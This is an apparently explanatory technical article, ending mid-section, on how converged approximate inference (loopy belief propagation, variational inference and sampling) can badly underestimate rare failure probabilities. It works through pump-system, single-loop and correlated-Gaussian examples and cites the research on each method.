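# When convergence of approximate inference gives false confidence in safety-relevant estimates

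## Approximate inference and the meanings of "converged"

Approximate inference estimates probabilities that would take too long to compute exactly. Engineers use it to diagnose faults and to estimate how often a system will fail, and AI developers use it to judge how far to trust a trained model's outputs. Most of the procedures start from a guess and revise it repeatedly until the output stops changing or several separate runs agree. People then say the procedure has converged.

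It is easy to mistake convergence, a property of the inference procedure, for a property of its answer. A procedure can converge to a probability that is many times too low. Estimates of rare failures are the most vulnerable to this error, for reasons of both arithmetic and computational complexity, and much of a safety assessment concerns rare failures.

### A system with two pumps

A cooling system has a main pump and a backup. Both draw on one power supply, so they fail together more often than two unrelated pumps would. The system has just passed an automatic self-test. It passes every time when both pumps work, half the time when only one has failed, and one time in ten when both have failed.

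| State | Prior probability | Chance of a clean test | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.97 | 1 | 0.970 | 98.88% |
| Only the main pump has failed | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.51% |
| Only the backup has failed | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.51% |
| Both have failed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.981 | 100% |

The fourth column sums to 0.981, which is the normalising constant, or the overall probability of a clean test. Dividing each entry by it gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the evidence. A marginal is the distribution of one variable with all the others summed out. Adding the posterior probabilities in the two rows where the main pump has failed gives its marginal probability of failure, 0.61%.

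A table for two pumps needs four rows. Each additional part that can either work or fail doubles the table, so 30 parts need about a billion rows and 100 parts need about 10^30. Even a single marginal depends on the whole table, because the normalising constant is a sum over every row. It is often possible to avoid enumerating the rows. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* describes exact algorithms that exploit independence between parts of a model and run much faster when the model is not highly interconnected. However, *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) reports that the worst-case time for computing all the marginals is still exponential in the size of the network.

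### Why no cheap method works on every model

A Bayesian network is a model in which the probabilities of each variable depend directly on only a few "parent" variables. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode a logical formula. Each variable in the formula is represented by a fair coin, and a final node is true only when the coins satisfy the formula. The probability that this node is true is the fraction of coin settings that satisfy the formula, so computing it would also show whether the formula has a solution.

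Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an approximate answer on every network is also NP-hard, whether the user asks for a small absolute error (within some ε of the true probability) or a small relative error (within some factor of it). The absolute result applies to any error bound below 0.5, and a program can meet a bound of 0.5 by always outputting 0.5. The hardness extends to randomised methods that succeed with high probability, unless two complexity classes that are widely believed to differ turn out to be equal.

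Much of the difficulty comes from conditioning on evidence. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (Pradhan and Dagum, 2013) points out that simple sampling can estimate, with little computation and to a given absolute error, both the probability of the evidence and the joint probability of the evidence and a failure. The posterior probability of failure is the ratio of the two, and the guarantee does not extend to that ratio. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance, estimating that chance to within 0.001 leaves the ratio almost unconstrained. Conditioning can also make sampling hard in diffusion models, which underlie many image generators. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves, under a basic cryptographic assumption, that in some cases every algorithm needs more than polynomial time to draw samples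 that fit a given measurement, even though sampling without the measurement is provably fast.

Inference is easy in networks without loops when every variable is discrete, but *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that adding continuous variables can make it impossible to approximate in polynomial time to an absolute error below 0.5, unless P = NP.

That condition is still open. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported in late November that the P versus NP question remained unsettled and that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Aaronson put his own confidence at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted by Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Its algorithm counts the solutions of certain logical formulas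 in less than exponential time, and counting of this kind is closely related to computing a normalising constant. The hypothesis can therefore no longer be used to argue that inference is hard, but *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) notes that the problem still takes more than polynomial time as far as anyone knows. There has been no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm for the same task amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

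These are all worst-case results. They rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to be accurate on every model, but a method can still do well on a particular model, or on most of the models that people care about. Accuracy on one class of models therefore does not automatically carry over to another.

### Three families of approximation

Belief propagation, the standard message-passing algorithm, computes a message for each link in a network. The message is a small table that summarises what the variables on one side of the link imply about the variable on the other. The algorithm repeatedly recomputes all the messages from their neighbours, and multiplies the messages arriving at a variable to estimate its marginal. This estimate is called a belief. On a network without loops, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds and the beliefs are exact. Ihler (2012) explains in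 *Accuracy Bounds for Belief Propagation* that on a network with loops, there may be several sets of messages at which the algorithm can settle, and possibly none of them gives the true marginals.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of some simpler family, for instance the distributions in which all variables are independent. "Closest" usually refers to KL divergence. For distributions p and q it is

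KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

an average, weighted by p, of the logarithm of the ratio between them. It is zero only when the two are equal, and its value depends on their order, since swapping p and q changes which distribution supplies the weights. The computation is then an optimisation, and it converges when further adjustment no longer improves the fit.

Sampling methods estimate probabilities by drawing random states and counting how often each occurs. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, each draw is a random modification of the last, under rules that make the long-run frequencies match the posterior. Pradhan and Dagum observe that such a chain is right only in the limit, and that its error is hard to estimate because successive draws are not independent. Importance sampling takes independent draws from an easier distribution and weights each by the ratio of the target density to the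 sampling density. If a program draws pump states from the prior, it will draw "both failed" 1% of the time, while the posterior probability is 0.10%, so each such draw gets a weight of about 0.1. The program does not need the normalising constant, because it can weight each draw by the chance of a clean test given that state and rescale at the end. For sampling, convergence means that a running average has settled or that separate runs agree.

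*Probabilistic Inference* distinguishes methods by their guarantees. Some return a range certain to contain the exact probability, some have an error that is small with a stated probability, and some are best-effort methods that may do badly in some cases. Many sampling methods have probabilistic guarantees of the second kind, and the textbook classes variational inference as best-effort. Belief propagation on a network with loops is also best-effort as people usually run it, although Ihler derived intervals around its beliefs that provably contain the true marginals.

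### Four questions inside "it converged"

Someone who hears that a computation converged may conclude that the output stopped changing, that the procedure reached the point it was designed to find, that this point is close to the exact answer, or that the model is right about the world. A convergence check directly measures the first and gives some evidence about the second. The pump example shows how each conclusion can be true when the next is false.

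Whether the output counts as having stopped changing depends on the chosen threshold. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013) counts belief propagation as converged when no belief changes by more than 0.0001 between rounds. In one of the paper's experiments, 98 of 100 cases met that threshold, and all 100 met a looser threshold of 0.001.

A stable output may still be far from the procedure's own target. Consider the importance sampler that draws pump states from the prior. Its estimates approach the exact posterior as the number of draws grows. But there is a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance that its first 100 draws include no double failure, in which case its estimate of the probability of double failure stays at exactly zero throughout. If double failures were ten times rarer, that chance would be 90%, and several separate runs would quite likely all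 give zero. Only more draws, or better-chosen ones, would reveal the problem.

More computation does not help when the best available approximation is itself wrong. Suppose an analyst approximates the exact posterior p with a distribution q that treats the pumps as independent, and chooses q to minimise KL(p‖q). The optimal q gives each pump its correct marginal failure probability, 0.61%. It therefore puts the probability of double failure at 0.61% of 0.61%, or 0.0037%. The exact figure is 0.10%, which is 27 times higher. This gap, which remains after the algorithm has fully converged, is called approximation error.

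Finally, exact inference can still give a wrong answer if the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer overlooks the shared power supply and assumes that each pump fails independently with a prior probability of 2%, which is the correct figure for each pump taken alone. Enumerating the four rows gives a posterior probability of double failure of 0.0041%, about 25 times too low if the original table describes the real system. The calculation involves no approximation, so the whole gap is model error. Using too restrictive a family of approximations leads to nearly the same number, so the engineer cannot tell from the number alone which mistake produced it. Correcting the model error requires adding the power supply to the model, while correcting the approximation error requires a richer family of approximations.

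### Why small probabilities are exposed

Absolute error is the difference between an estimate and the true value, and relative error is their ratio. The two give similar impressions of accuracy for probabilities near one half, but an estimate of a small probability can have a small absolute error and a large relative one. Suppose the true probability of a failure is 5% and an algorithm outputs 0.6%, as belief propagation can when it counts evidence more than once. The absolute error is 4.4 percentage points, which would seem acceptable in a table of average errors, but the estimate is too low by a factor of about eight. Anyone who used it to plan for the expected number of failures would prepare for about an eighth of them.

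Measures of overall closeness have the same weakness. The approximation that treats the pumps as independent has a KL divergence of only 0.0026 from the exact posterior (0.0010 in the other order), and no event's probability differs between the two by more than 0.2 percentage points. Yet its probability of a double failure is wrong by a factor of 27. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, proved that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) while the relative error of some marginal is arbitrarily large. They also proved that even finding an approximation that is close overall is NP-hard if the approximating model must allow quick computation of marginals.

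Sampling can control relative error, but rarer events require more draws. A standard bound that Pradhan and Dagum give for the number of yes-or-no draws is N = (4 / με²) ln(2/δ), where μ is the true probability, ε the tolerated relative error and δ the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, N is about 3,000 when μ is one half and about 1.5 million when μ is 0.1%. The formula also requires μ, which is the number the user is trying to find. Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even deciding whether the required N is finite, which is equivalent to deciding whether the event is possible, is NP-hard.

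The hardness results concern networks with extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero; where a network may contain them, approximation in any sense is NP-hard. Huggins explains that the difficulty depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest probability that a variable's state can have as its parents vary. A valve that jams one time in a million whatever else happens therefore causes no difficulty. A pump that fails one time in a million with power and nine times in ten without it has a ratio of 900,000, and models of engineered systems contain many such links.

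## Loopy belief propagation: evidence counted more than once

Belief propagation is often accurate on networks with loops. When it errs there, it typically counts the same evidence more than once, which can make the resulting belief far too confident. For a network with a single loop, an exact formula gives the size of the error. The formula shows that fast convergence goes with a small absolute error but is a poor guide to the accuracy of a small probability.

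### The message update

Take a network whose variables interact in pairs. Each variable i has a table φ_i(x_i) holding the evidence about that variable alone. Each link has a table ψ_ij(x_i, x_j) that scores how compatible two neighbouring states are. The probability of a complete assignment of states is proportional to the product of all the tables. In each round, the message from variable i to its neighbour j is

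m_i→j(x_j) ∝ Σ ψ_ij(x_i, x_j) φ_i(x_i) Π m_k→i(x_i).

The sum runs over the states of i, and the product runs over all neighbours k of i except j. The sign ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the result to add up to 1. The belief at i also includes the variable's own evidence:

b_i(x_i) ∝ φ_i(x_i) Π m_k→i(x_i), with the product now over all neighbours.

Leaving j out of the first product stops information that came from j from going straight back to j as if it were new. On a tree, this is enough to prevent double counting. Cutting the link between i and j splits the tree in two, and the message from i to j depends only on evidence from i's side. The messages that meet at a variable draw on separate evidence, so they can be multiplied. Beliefs on a tree are therefore exact after as many rounds as there are links on the longest path.

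In a ring of three variables A, B and C, the same precaution only delays the return of evidence to its source. Evidence from A cannot come straight back from B, but it can pass from B to C and then to A, where the update treats it as independent information.

### The unwrapped network

*Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops* (Weiss, 1997) analysed the repetition by unwrapping the loop into a chain. The chain is centred on A and contains, as separate variables, everything that can influence A's belief after a given number of rounds. B and C are on either side of A. Beyond B is a copy of C, beyond C is a copy of B, and three links out on each side is a copy of A with its own copy of A's evidence. The pattern then repeats. Belief propagation is exact on the chain because it has no loops, and the messages that reach the central A are identical to those in the ring. A belief computed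 on the ring is therefore the correct posterior for a different model, in which A's evidence appears again at every third position.

Another round of messages adds copies at both ends of the chain. The algorithm converges when these additions no longer affect the middle. The copies near the middle still affect it, so further rounds cannot remove the repeated evidence.

Suppose that neighbours in the ring tend to be in the same state, so each link table has 0.9 for equal states and 0.1 for different ones. The only evidence is at A, and it favours state 1 over state 2 by 0.70 to 0.30. The exact marginal of A is also 0.70, because the links favour neither state. Starting from uniform messages, the algorithm gives A a belief of 0.70 in the first two rounds. In the third round, A's evidence arrives back from both sides and the belief rises to 0.843. It reaches 0.883 after six rounds and 0.896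 after nine, and it converges to 0.902. The belief was exact until the evidence had gone round the ring, and running the algorithm to convergence made it less accurate. Separate runs would not reveal the error, because the algorithm can settle at only one set of messages on this ring and so always ends at 0.902.

### The exact error on a single loop

Weiss's formula for the error comes from following a message once around the ring. On the way, the algorithm multiplies the message by every link table and by the evidence at every variable, including A's own. The product of all these is the loop matrix C. In the example it is

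C = M³D = [0.529, 0.073; 0.171, 0.227],

where M is the link table, D is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.70 and 0.30, and the semicolon separates the two rows.

Going round repeatedly means multiplying by C repeatedly. This turns any starting message towards the principal eigenvector of C, a direction that C stretches without rotating. Call its eigenvalue λ1 and the other eigenvalue λ2. Write C = PΛP⁻¹, with the eigenvectors as the columns of P and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. At convergence, the message arriving from one side is proportional to the first column of P. The message from the other side, multiplied by A's evidence, is proportional to the first row of P⁻¹. The belief in state i is the product of the two:

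b_i = P_i1 (P⁻¹)_1i.

The exact marginal also comes from C. Its diagonal entry C_ii adds up the weights of all assignments around the ring in which A is in state i. Dividing by the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals λ1 + λ2, gives p_i = C_ii / (λ1 + λ2). For binary variables, expanding C_ii in eigenvectors gives two terms:

C_ii = λ1 P_i1 (P⁻¹)_1i + λ2 P_i2 (P⁻¹)_2i.

The first product of entries is b_i. The second must be 1 − b_i, because P times its inverse has ones on the diagonal. So, for either state,

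p = (λ1·b + λ2·(1 − b)) / (λ1 + λ2).

In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.566 and 0.190, and a belief of 0.902 gives back the exact 0.70. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the direction of the error easier to see:

p − ½ = (b − ½) · (λ1 − λ2) / (λ1 + λ2).

The fraction is always positive, so the belief and the exact marginal lie on the same side of one half. If λ2 is positive, the fraction is below 1 and the belief is overconfident. If λ2 is negative, the belief is underconfident, as happens when the link tables are reversed so that they favour neighbours in different states. Evidence for state 1 is then reversed three times and returns to A as evidence for state 2. The eigenvalues are 0.472 and −0.228, and the belief is 0.570, although the exact marginal is still 0.70.

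Belief propagation can therefore be useful even when its probabilities are wrong. Its most famous success is in decoding turbo codes, which are error-correcting codes for noisy channels. A decoder has to decide whether each bit is 0 or 1, and a belief of 0.902 leads to the same decision as a probability of 0.70. Weiss's intuition was that the loop repeats all the evidence about equally often, which exaggerates the preference for the best assignment without changing which one is best. But turbo codes have many loops, so the single-loop proof does not cover them. Even with one loop, the guarantee applies only to binary variables on the loop. A variable attached to the loop but not on it receives the loop's evidence several times and other evidence once, and in one of Weiss's simulations belief propagation favored the less likely value of such a variable.

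A user can also correct the belief. Rearranging the formula gives

p = b − (2b − 1) · λ2 / (λ1 + λ2).

Weiss's memo prints this with a plus sign, which would turn 0.902 into 1.10. The correction requires only the ratio of the eigenvalues, which can be estimated from the messages as they converge. With each trip around the loop, the change in a message shrinks by a factor that approaches |λ2|/λ1. λ2 is positive if successive changes keep the same direction and negative if they alternate. Weiss applied the correction to a ring of four binary variables and recovered the exact marginals to machine precision.

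### Fast convergence and rare failures

The same ratio controls the speed of convergence and the absolute error. When λ2 is much smaller than λ1, the messages converge quickly and the correction term is small. Weiss concluded that rapid convergence goes with small error, and simulations on loops of three-state variables supported this. The conclusion holds for absolute error. In the table below, the ring has its original link tables, and the evidence at A gives the probability that A has failed.

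| Exact probability of failure | Converged belief | Absolute error | Too low by a factor of | Change remaining after each trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.8% | 20.2 points | 3.1 | 34% |
| 5% | 0.60% | 4.4 points | 8.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.09 points | 9.6 | 0.09% |

The first row is the earlier example, with probabilities given for the other state. Going down the table, convergence gets faster and the absolute error shrinks, but the relative error grows. When failure is very unlikely, the two messages that return to A reflect near certainty that A is working, and each multiplies the odds of failure by 0.244/0.756, or about a third. As failure becomes rarer, the belief therefore approaches about a tenth of the exact probability, and the algorithm converges almost immediately.

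With the reversed link tables, loopy belief propagation turns the 5% failure probability into a belief of 22%. An engineer who knows only that a network has a loop cannot tell whether the estimate errs in the safe or the dangerous direction.

### Right means and wrong variances

Exact results extend to any number of loops when the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each message then consists of a mean and a variance. Weiss and Freeman (1999), in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology*, proved that all the means are exact whenever the algorithm reaches a fixed point, meaning a set of messages that another round leaves unchanged. The variances are generally wrong, because the correct variance of a variable is the sum of its covariances with all its copies in the unwrapped tree, and the algorithm keeps only its covariance with itself.

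In their simulation on a 25-by-25 grid, the means matched the exact ones to machine precision, but the variances were too small. The median error in the variance was 0.018, against a mean true variance of 0.322, and the error was larger at variables that converged more slowly. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but small errors in a variance can cause large relative errors in tail probabilities. Consider three variables in a ring whose precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) has 1 on the diagonal and −0.4 elsewhere. The exact variance of each is 2.14, but belief propagation converges to 1.67, and checking the means alone would not reveal the error. If failure means exceeding the mean by four true standard deviations, its exact probability is 32 in a million. The converged variance gives 2.9 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 11.

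### Experiments on networks with many loops

Murphy and colleagues asked whether belief propagation works on networks that have many loops and nothing to do with error correction. They compared its beliefs with exact marginals on four networks:

- PYRAMID, a layered network of the kind common in image analysis, with random probabilities.
- toyQMR, a small random network of diseases and symptoms.
- ALARM, which medical experts built for monitoring patients in intensive care.
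- QMR-DT, a diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

On the first three networks, the algorithm always converged, in 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the beliefs closely tracked the exact marginals. On QMR-DT, the researchers tested the four patient cases for which exact answers were available, and the algorithm converged on none of them. Nearly every belief alternated between two quite different values. The exact probability often, but not always, lay between them, and averaging the two values gave very poor results.

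The oscillation seems to come from the probabilities more than from the size of the network. Most diseases in QMR-DT have a prior probability of around 0.001. When the researchers replaced these priors with random values between 0 and 1, the algorithm converged on all four cases and its beliefs were accurate. When they gave the small toyQMR network low priors, it began to oscillate too. Weak links between diseases and findings had a similar effect. The researchers suspected that the problem was unusual evidence, since many positive findings are surprising when every disease is rare. But the algorithm still converged when they gave PYRAMID untypical evidence, and they left the mechanism unexplained.

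They also tried to stop the oscillation by damping, which replaces each new message with a weighted average of the new and previous messages. With a weight of 0.1 on the previous message, three of the four QMR-DT cases converged, usually within 10 to 15 rounds, but several beliefs in each of the three were badly wrong. Damping affects whether the algorithm reaches a fixed point but doesn't change the fixed points themselves, because a message equal to its predecessor also equals the average of the two.

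Murphy and colleagues suggested from the undamped runs that convergence might serve as a test of whether the method suits a problem, because convergence had gone with accuracy and oscillation shows up within a few rounds. The damped runs weaken that proposal, because a small change to the algorithm allowed three unsuitable cases to pass. The evidence for accuracy also consists mainly of plots of beliefs against exact marginals on a scale from 0 to 1, where a belief of 0.6% for an event with a probability of 5% sits close to the diagonal.

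### The Bethe free energy and its many minima

A fixed point has an interpretation that does not refer to messages. The exact distribution is the one that minimises a quantity called the free energy, whose minimum value is −log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. Evaluating the free energy takes a sum over every joint state. The Bethe free energy replaces it with a sum over local pieces:

F = Σ_α Σ P_α log(P_α / Ψ_α) − Σ_β (n_β − 1) Σ P_β log P_β.

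Here α runs over the tables in the model, Ψ_α is a table, and P_α is the estimated joint distribution of its variables. The index β runs over the variables, P_β is a variable's estimated marginal, and n_β is the number of tables that contain it. The inner sums run over states. The second term compensates for counting each variable once per table. The local distributions must agree on any variables they share. The formula is exact on a tree.

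Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss showed that the fixed points of belief propagation are the stationary points of F, where it is locally flat. Heskes, in *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation*, proved that every stable fixed point is a local minimum of F. The converse is false, because belief propagation may move away from a minimum even if it starts right beside it. In Heskes's example with four variables, the undamped algorithm cycled, and heavy damping only made the cycle smoother. A slower "double-loop" algorithm, which minimises F directly, did converge. Damping can therefore correct an excessive step size but not an unstable fixed point.

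The quantity −F approximates log Z but does not bound it. On a single ring, the exact Z is λ1 + λ2, while the Bethe estimate is only λ1. In the first example, the estimate is 0.566 and the exact value is 0.756. With the links reversed, the estimate is 0.472 and the exact value is 0.244. A user therefore cannot tell from F whether the estimate is too high or too low.

On networks with several loops, F can have several minima, and the algorithm may settle at a poor one. In *Fixed Points of Belief Propagation*, Knoll, Mehta and colleagues (2016) rewrote the fixed-point conditions as polynomial equations and found every solution. They studied 1,681 versions of a 3-by-3 grid, each with one coupling strength for all links and one strength of local evidence for all variables. They measured error as twice the mean squared difference between belief and exact marginal. Belief propagation converged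 on every version, but its average error was 0.197, compared with 0.016 for the best available fixed points. The error was largest in a region where neighbours strongly prefer to differ. There it was 0.836, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.65 in a probability, compared with 0.050 for the best fixed points.

The same study also found failures of the opposite kind. On a fully connected network of four variables with strong repulsion, belief propagation never reached the only fixed point, even though that point was accurate. Whether belief propagation converged therefore did not show how accurate its fixed points were.

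Knoll (2022), in *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation*, used a specially constructed class of models to show that the fixed point with the lowest Bethe free energy does not always give the most accurate marginals. Averaging the stable fixed points, with weights that depend on their Bethe free energy, did much better on the grids and cut the average error to 0.004. But finding them all for a grid of only nine variables took 17 seconds on a cluster of 160 processors, while belief propagation took less than a millisecond.

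Adjusting the model's parameters cannot always correct the beliefs, because for many distributions no parameter setting makes belief propagation converge to the correct marginals. This happens whenever there is a direction in which the Bethe free energy does not curve upwards at those marginals, so they cannot be a stable minimum. Every learning procedure built on belief propagation then fails, and the beliefs may be worse after learning than before. Averaging the beliefs from several slightly perturbed models can reach such marginals, even though each model's beliefs are inaccurate.

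### Bounding the error

The most direct way to address these problems is to calculate how wrong a belief could be. Ihler compares the unwrapped tree with a shorter one, in which each branch stops as soon as it returns to a variable it has already visited. The omitted parts contain the recycled evidence. Each link weakens the influence of whatever lies beyond it by an amount that depends on the link's strength. Ihler can therefore calculate the largest effect that anything at the cut points could have on the belief. For binary variables, the exact marginal is the answer on the shorter tree for some setting of the cut points, so it must lie within the calculated range. Ihler extended the guarantee to variables with more than two states.

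For the three-variable ring, this calculation bounds the exact odds of failure to within a factor of 92 of the believed odds. The resulting interval around the belief of 0.6% runs from 0.007% to 36%. It contains the exact 5%, and it is wide enough to show that 0.6% should not be quoted as an estimate, but it is too wide to plan with. The intervals are tight where links are weak and the algorithm converges quickly, and they give little information when it converges slowly or has widely separated fixed points. The full calculation can take exponential time, but stopping early still gives a valid, looser interval. Ihler compared the intervals on 3-by-3 grids with an older kind based on spanning trees, which did better when links were very strong. Both kinds provably contain the exact marginal, so their overlap does too.

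### Correcting for loops

Other methods reduce the error itself. Mooij and Kappen (2006), in *Loop corrections for approximate inference*, remove one variable and every table that mentions it, which breaks all the loops through that variable. They use an approximate method to estimate how the variable's former neighbours depend on each other in the remaining network, then put the variable back. They repeat this for every variable, then adjust the estimates to agree with each other, which cancels part of the remaining error. In the three-variable ring, removing A leaves a chain, so the answer for A is exact. On larger networks, the corrected error was often about the square of the original, so an error of 0.01 would fall to around 0.0001. The method requires a joint calculation over all of a variable's neighbours, which becomes infeasible when there are many neighbours.

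Recent work concentrates on short loops, which bring evidence back after the fewest steps. An earlier method, KCN, groups the short loops around each variable into a neighbourhood and treats it exactly. Hack (2025), in *Belief propagation for networks with loops*, pointed out that KCN does unnecessary computation on variables that do not depend on each other. Even on a tree, where ordinary belief propagation is exact, KCN's running time grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. Hack's method instead passes messages between the overlaps of neighbourhoods. It is exact when no loop exceeds the chosen size limit and approximate otherwise.

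Yang, Wang and Lan (*Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs*, 2026) extended the approach to models whose tables involve more than two variables and to continuous quantities. They tested it by estimating voltage angles in four standard models of power grids, with 14, 118, 300 and 1,354 buses (junctions). Ordinary belief propagation did not converge within 300 rounds on the three larger grids. On the smallest, it converged to accurate means but inaccurate variances, as the theory of Gaussian models predicts. The new method found exact means and variances on the three smaller grids once its neighbourhoods were large enough. On the 1,354-bus grid, its results were still approximate at the largest neighbourhood size tested.

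The method is guaranteed to be exact once the neighbourhoods reach a size set by the longest loop in the network, but finding the longest loop is NP-hard. A smaller size may be enough, as it was on three of the grids, which the researchers could confirm by comparing the results with exact answers. They could not have confirmed it from convergence, because with moderately large neighbourhoods the method converged within 50 rounds on all four grids, including the one where its answers were not exact.

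### Combining the answers of language models

*From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi, 2026) uses belief propagation to combine several language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model is a variable whose initial belief is the probabilities it assigns to the options. Other nodes pass messages between the models and weight them by past accuracy, confidence and expertise in the subject.

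Language models trained to follow instructions often put nearly all their probability on one option, so incoming messages have almost no effect. The method therefore softens the beliefs first, by raising each probability to the power 1/T, with T above 1, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, a belief split 0.99 to 0.01 becomes 0.91 to 0.09. The method also computes every update from a model's initial belief rather than its latest one, so that the same message cannot add more weight each round.

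On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combination answered 43.6% correctly, compared with 37.3% for a majority vote of the same models and 40.5% for the best competing method of combining models. On each of two broader tests, it beat the best competitor by only 0.6 percentage points. As with turbo codes, these scores depend only on which option has the highest belief. The method also sharpens the beliefs again before it chooses, so a final belief of 0.95 may reflect the sharpening as much as the evidence. The results support using the method to pick an answer, but before acting on its confidence, a developer would have to check how often answers given at 0.95 are right.

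## Variational inference: the best fit in too narrow a family

Variational inference avoids two weaknesses of loopy belief propagation. Its objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the normalising constant, and its standard algorithm never makes that objective worse, so it cannot oscillate. But the algorithm searches only one family of distributions. If every member of that family lacks some feature of the posterior, the algorithm still converges smoothly, but to an answer without that feature, and the objective does not show how much is missing.

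### The evidence lower bound

Let z stand for the unknowns and x for the evidence. The normalising constant of the posterior p(z|x) is then p(x), and its logarithm is called the log evidence. The joint probability p(z, x) is easy to compute for any particular z, because it is the prior probability of z times the chance of the evidence given z. It also equals p(x) times p(z|x). For any distribution q over the unknowns, therefore,

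E_q[log p(z, x) − log q(z)] = log p(x) − KL(q‖p(z|x)),

where E_q is an average over draws from q. The left-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can never exceed the log evidence, because a KL divergence is never negative. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The algorithm can therefore minimise the divergence without ever knowing its value.

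The user does not know its value either. *On the convergence of CAVI for Bayesian PCA* (2025) points out that the KL divergence would be natural to monitor but requires the intractable normalising constant, so people monitor the ELBO instead. Suppose the ELBO levels off at −412.6. The log evidence could be −412.5, which would mean a nearly perfect fit, or −380, which would mean a very poor one. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) concludes that there is no particular ELBO value at which a fit becomes trustworthy.

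### Coordinate updates

The most common family is the mean-field family, in which every unknown is independent of the others, so that q(z) is a product of factors q_i(z_i). Coordinate ascent improves one factor at a time while holding the rest fixed. The best choice for factor i is

log q_i(z_i) = E[log p(z, x)] + constant,

where the average is over all the other factors.

In the pump example, suppose the algorithm starts with the backup's failure probability set to zero. The odds that the main pump has failed are then 0.005 to 0.970 (each state's prior times its chance of a clean test), which is a probability of 0.513%. Updating the backup next gives it a failure probability of 0.522%. Updating the main pump again gives 0.523%, and further updates change nothing at this precision.

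The fitted probability of failure for each pump is 0.523%, slightly below the exact figure of 0.61%. But the fitted probability of a double failure is 0.523% × 0.523%, or 0.0027%, while the exact figure is 0.10%, 37 times higher. The ELBO has stopped at −0.0201 and the log evidence is −0.0192, so a 37-fold error in the probability of the most dangerous outcome accounts for a gap of only 0.0009.

Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe the usual practice of stopping once the change in the ELBO falls below a small threshold. They also warn that coordinate ascent guarantees only a local optimum. When they fitted a mixture model from ten random starting points, each run ended at a different ELBO, so at least nine of them missed the best fit. Agreement between runs is less informative, as a simpler example shows.

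### Two correlated variables

Let the exact posterior be a Gaussian distribution over two variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. Its probability lies along a narrow diagonal ridge. Now fit two independent Gaussians. Once their means are correct, the divergence depends only on their variances v1 and v2:

KL(q‖p) = ½ [ (v1 + v2)/0.19 − ln v1 − ln v2 + ln 0.19 − 2 ].

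Setting the derivative with respect to v1 to zero gives v1 = 0.19, and v2 is the same. This is 1 − 0.9², the variance one variable would still have if the other were known. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that, for any number of Gaussian variables, each fitted variance is the variance that variable would still have if all the others were known. It equals one over the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix and is never larger than the true variance.

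The shrinkage comes from the order of the arguments in KL(q‖p). The average is over draws from q, so the divergence increases sharply when q puts probability off the ridge, where p is tiny, but only slightly when q leaves the ends of the ridge uncovered, because few draws land there. Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), would give each variable its correct variance of 1, but that requires averages over the posterior, which the user cannot compute.

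At the optimum, the divergence is −½ ln 0.19, or 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Coordinate ascent sets each variance to 0.19 at its first update. After that, only the means move, and each update sets one mean to 0.9 times the other. The ELBO rises, flattens and stops 0.83 nats below the log evidence. There is only one optimum, so runs from every starting point end there. *On the Convergence of Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2023) establishes conditions under which such updates converge exponentially fast when there are two blocks of variables, at a rate set by a generalised correlation between the blocks. The guarantee is about convergence to the best factorised fit, which in this example is still 0.83 nats from the true posterior.

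The table shows the result for each variable, their sum and their difference. The last column gives the fitted probability that the quantity exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations of the exact distribution. The correct probability in every row is 1.35 in 1,000.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Fitted variance | Fitted tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either variable | 1.00 | 0.19 | 3 in a trillion |
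| Sum | 3.80 | 0.38 | 1 in 10^21 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | 15 in 1,000 |

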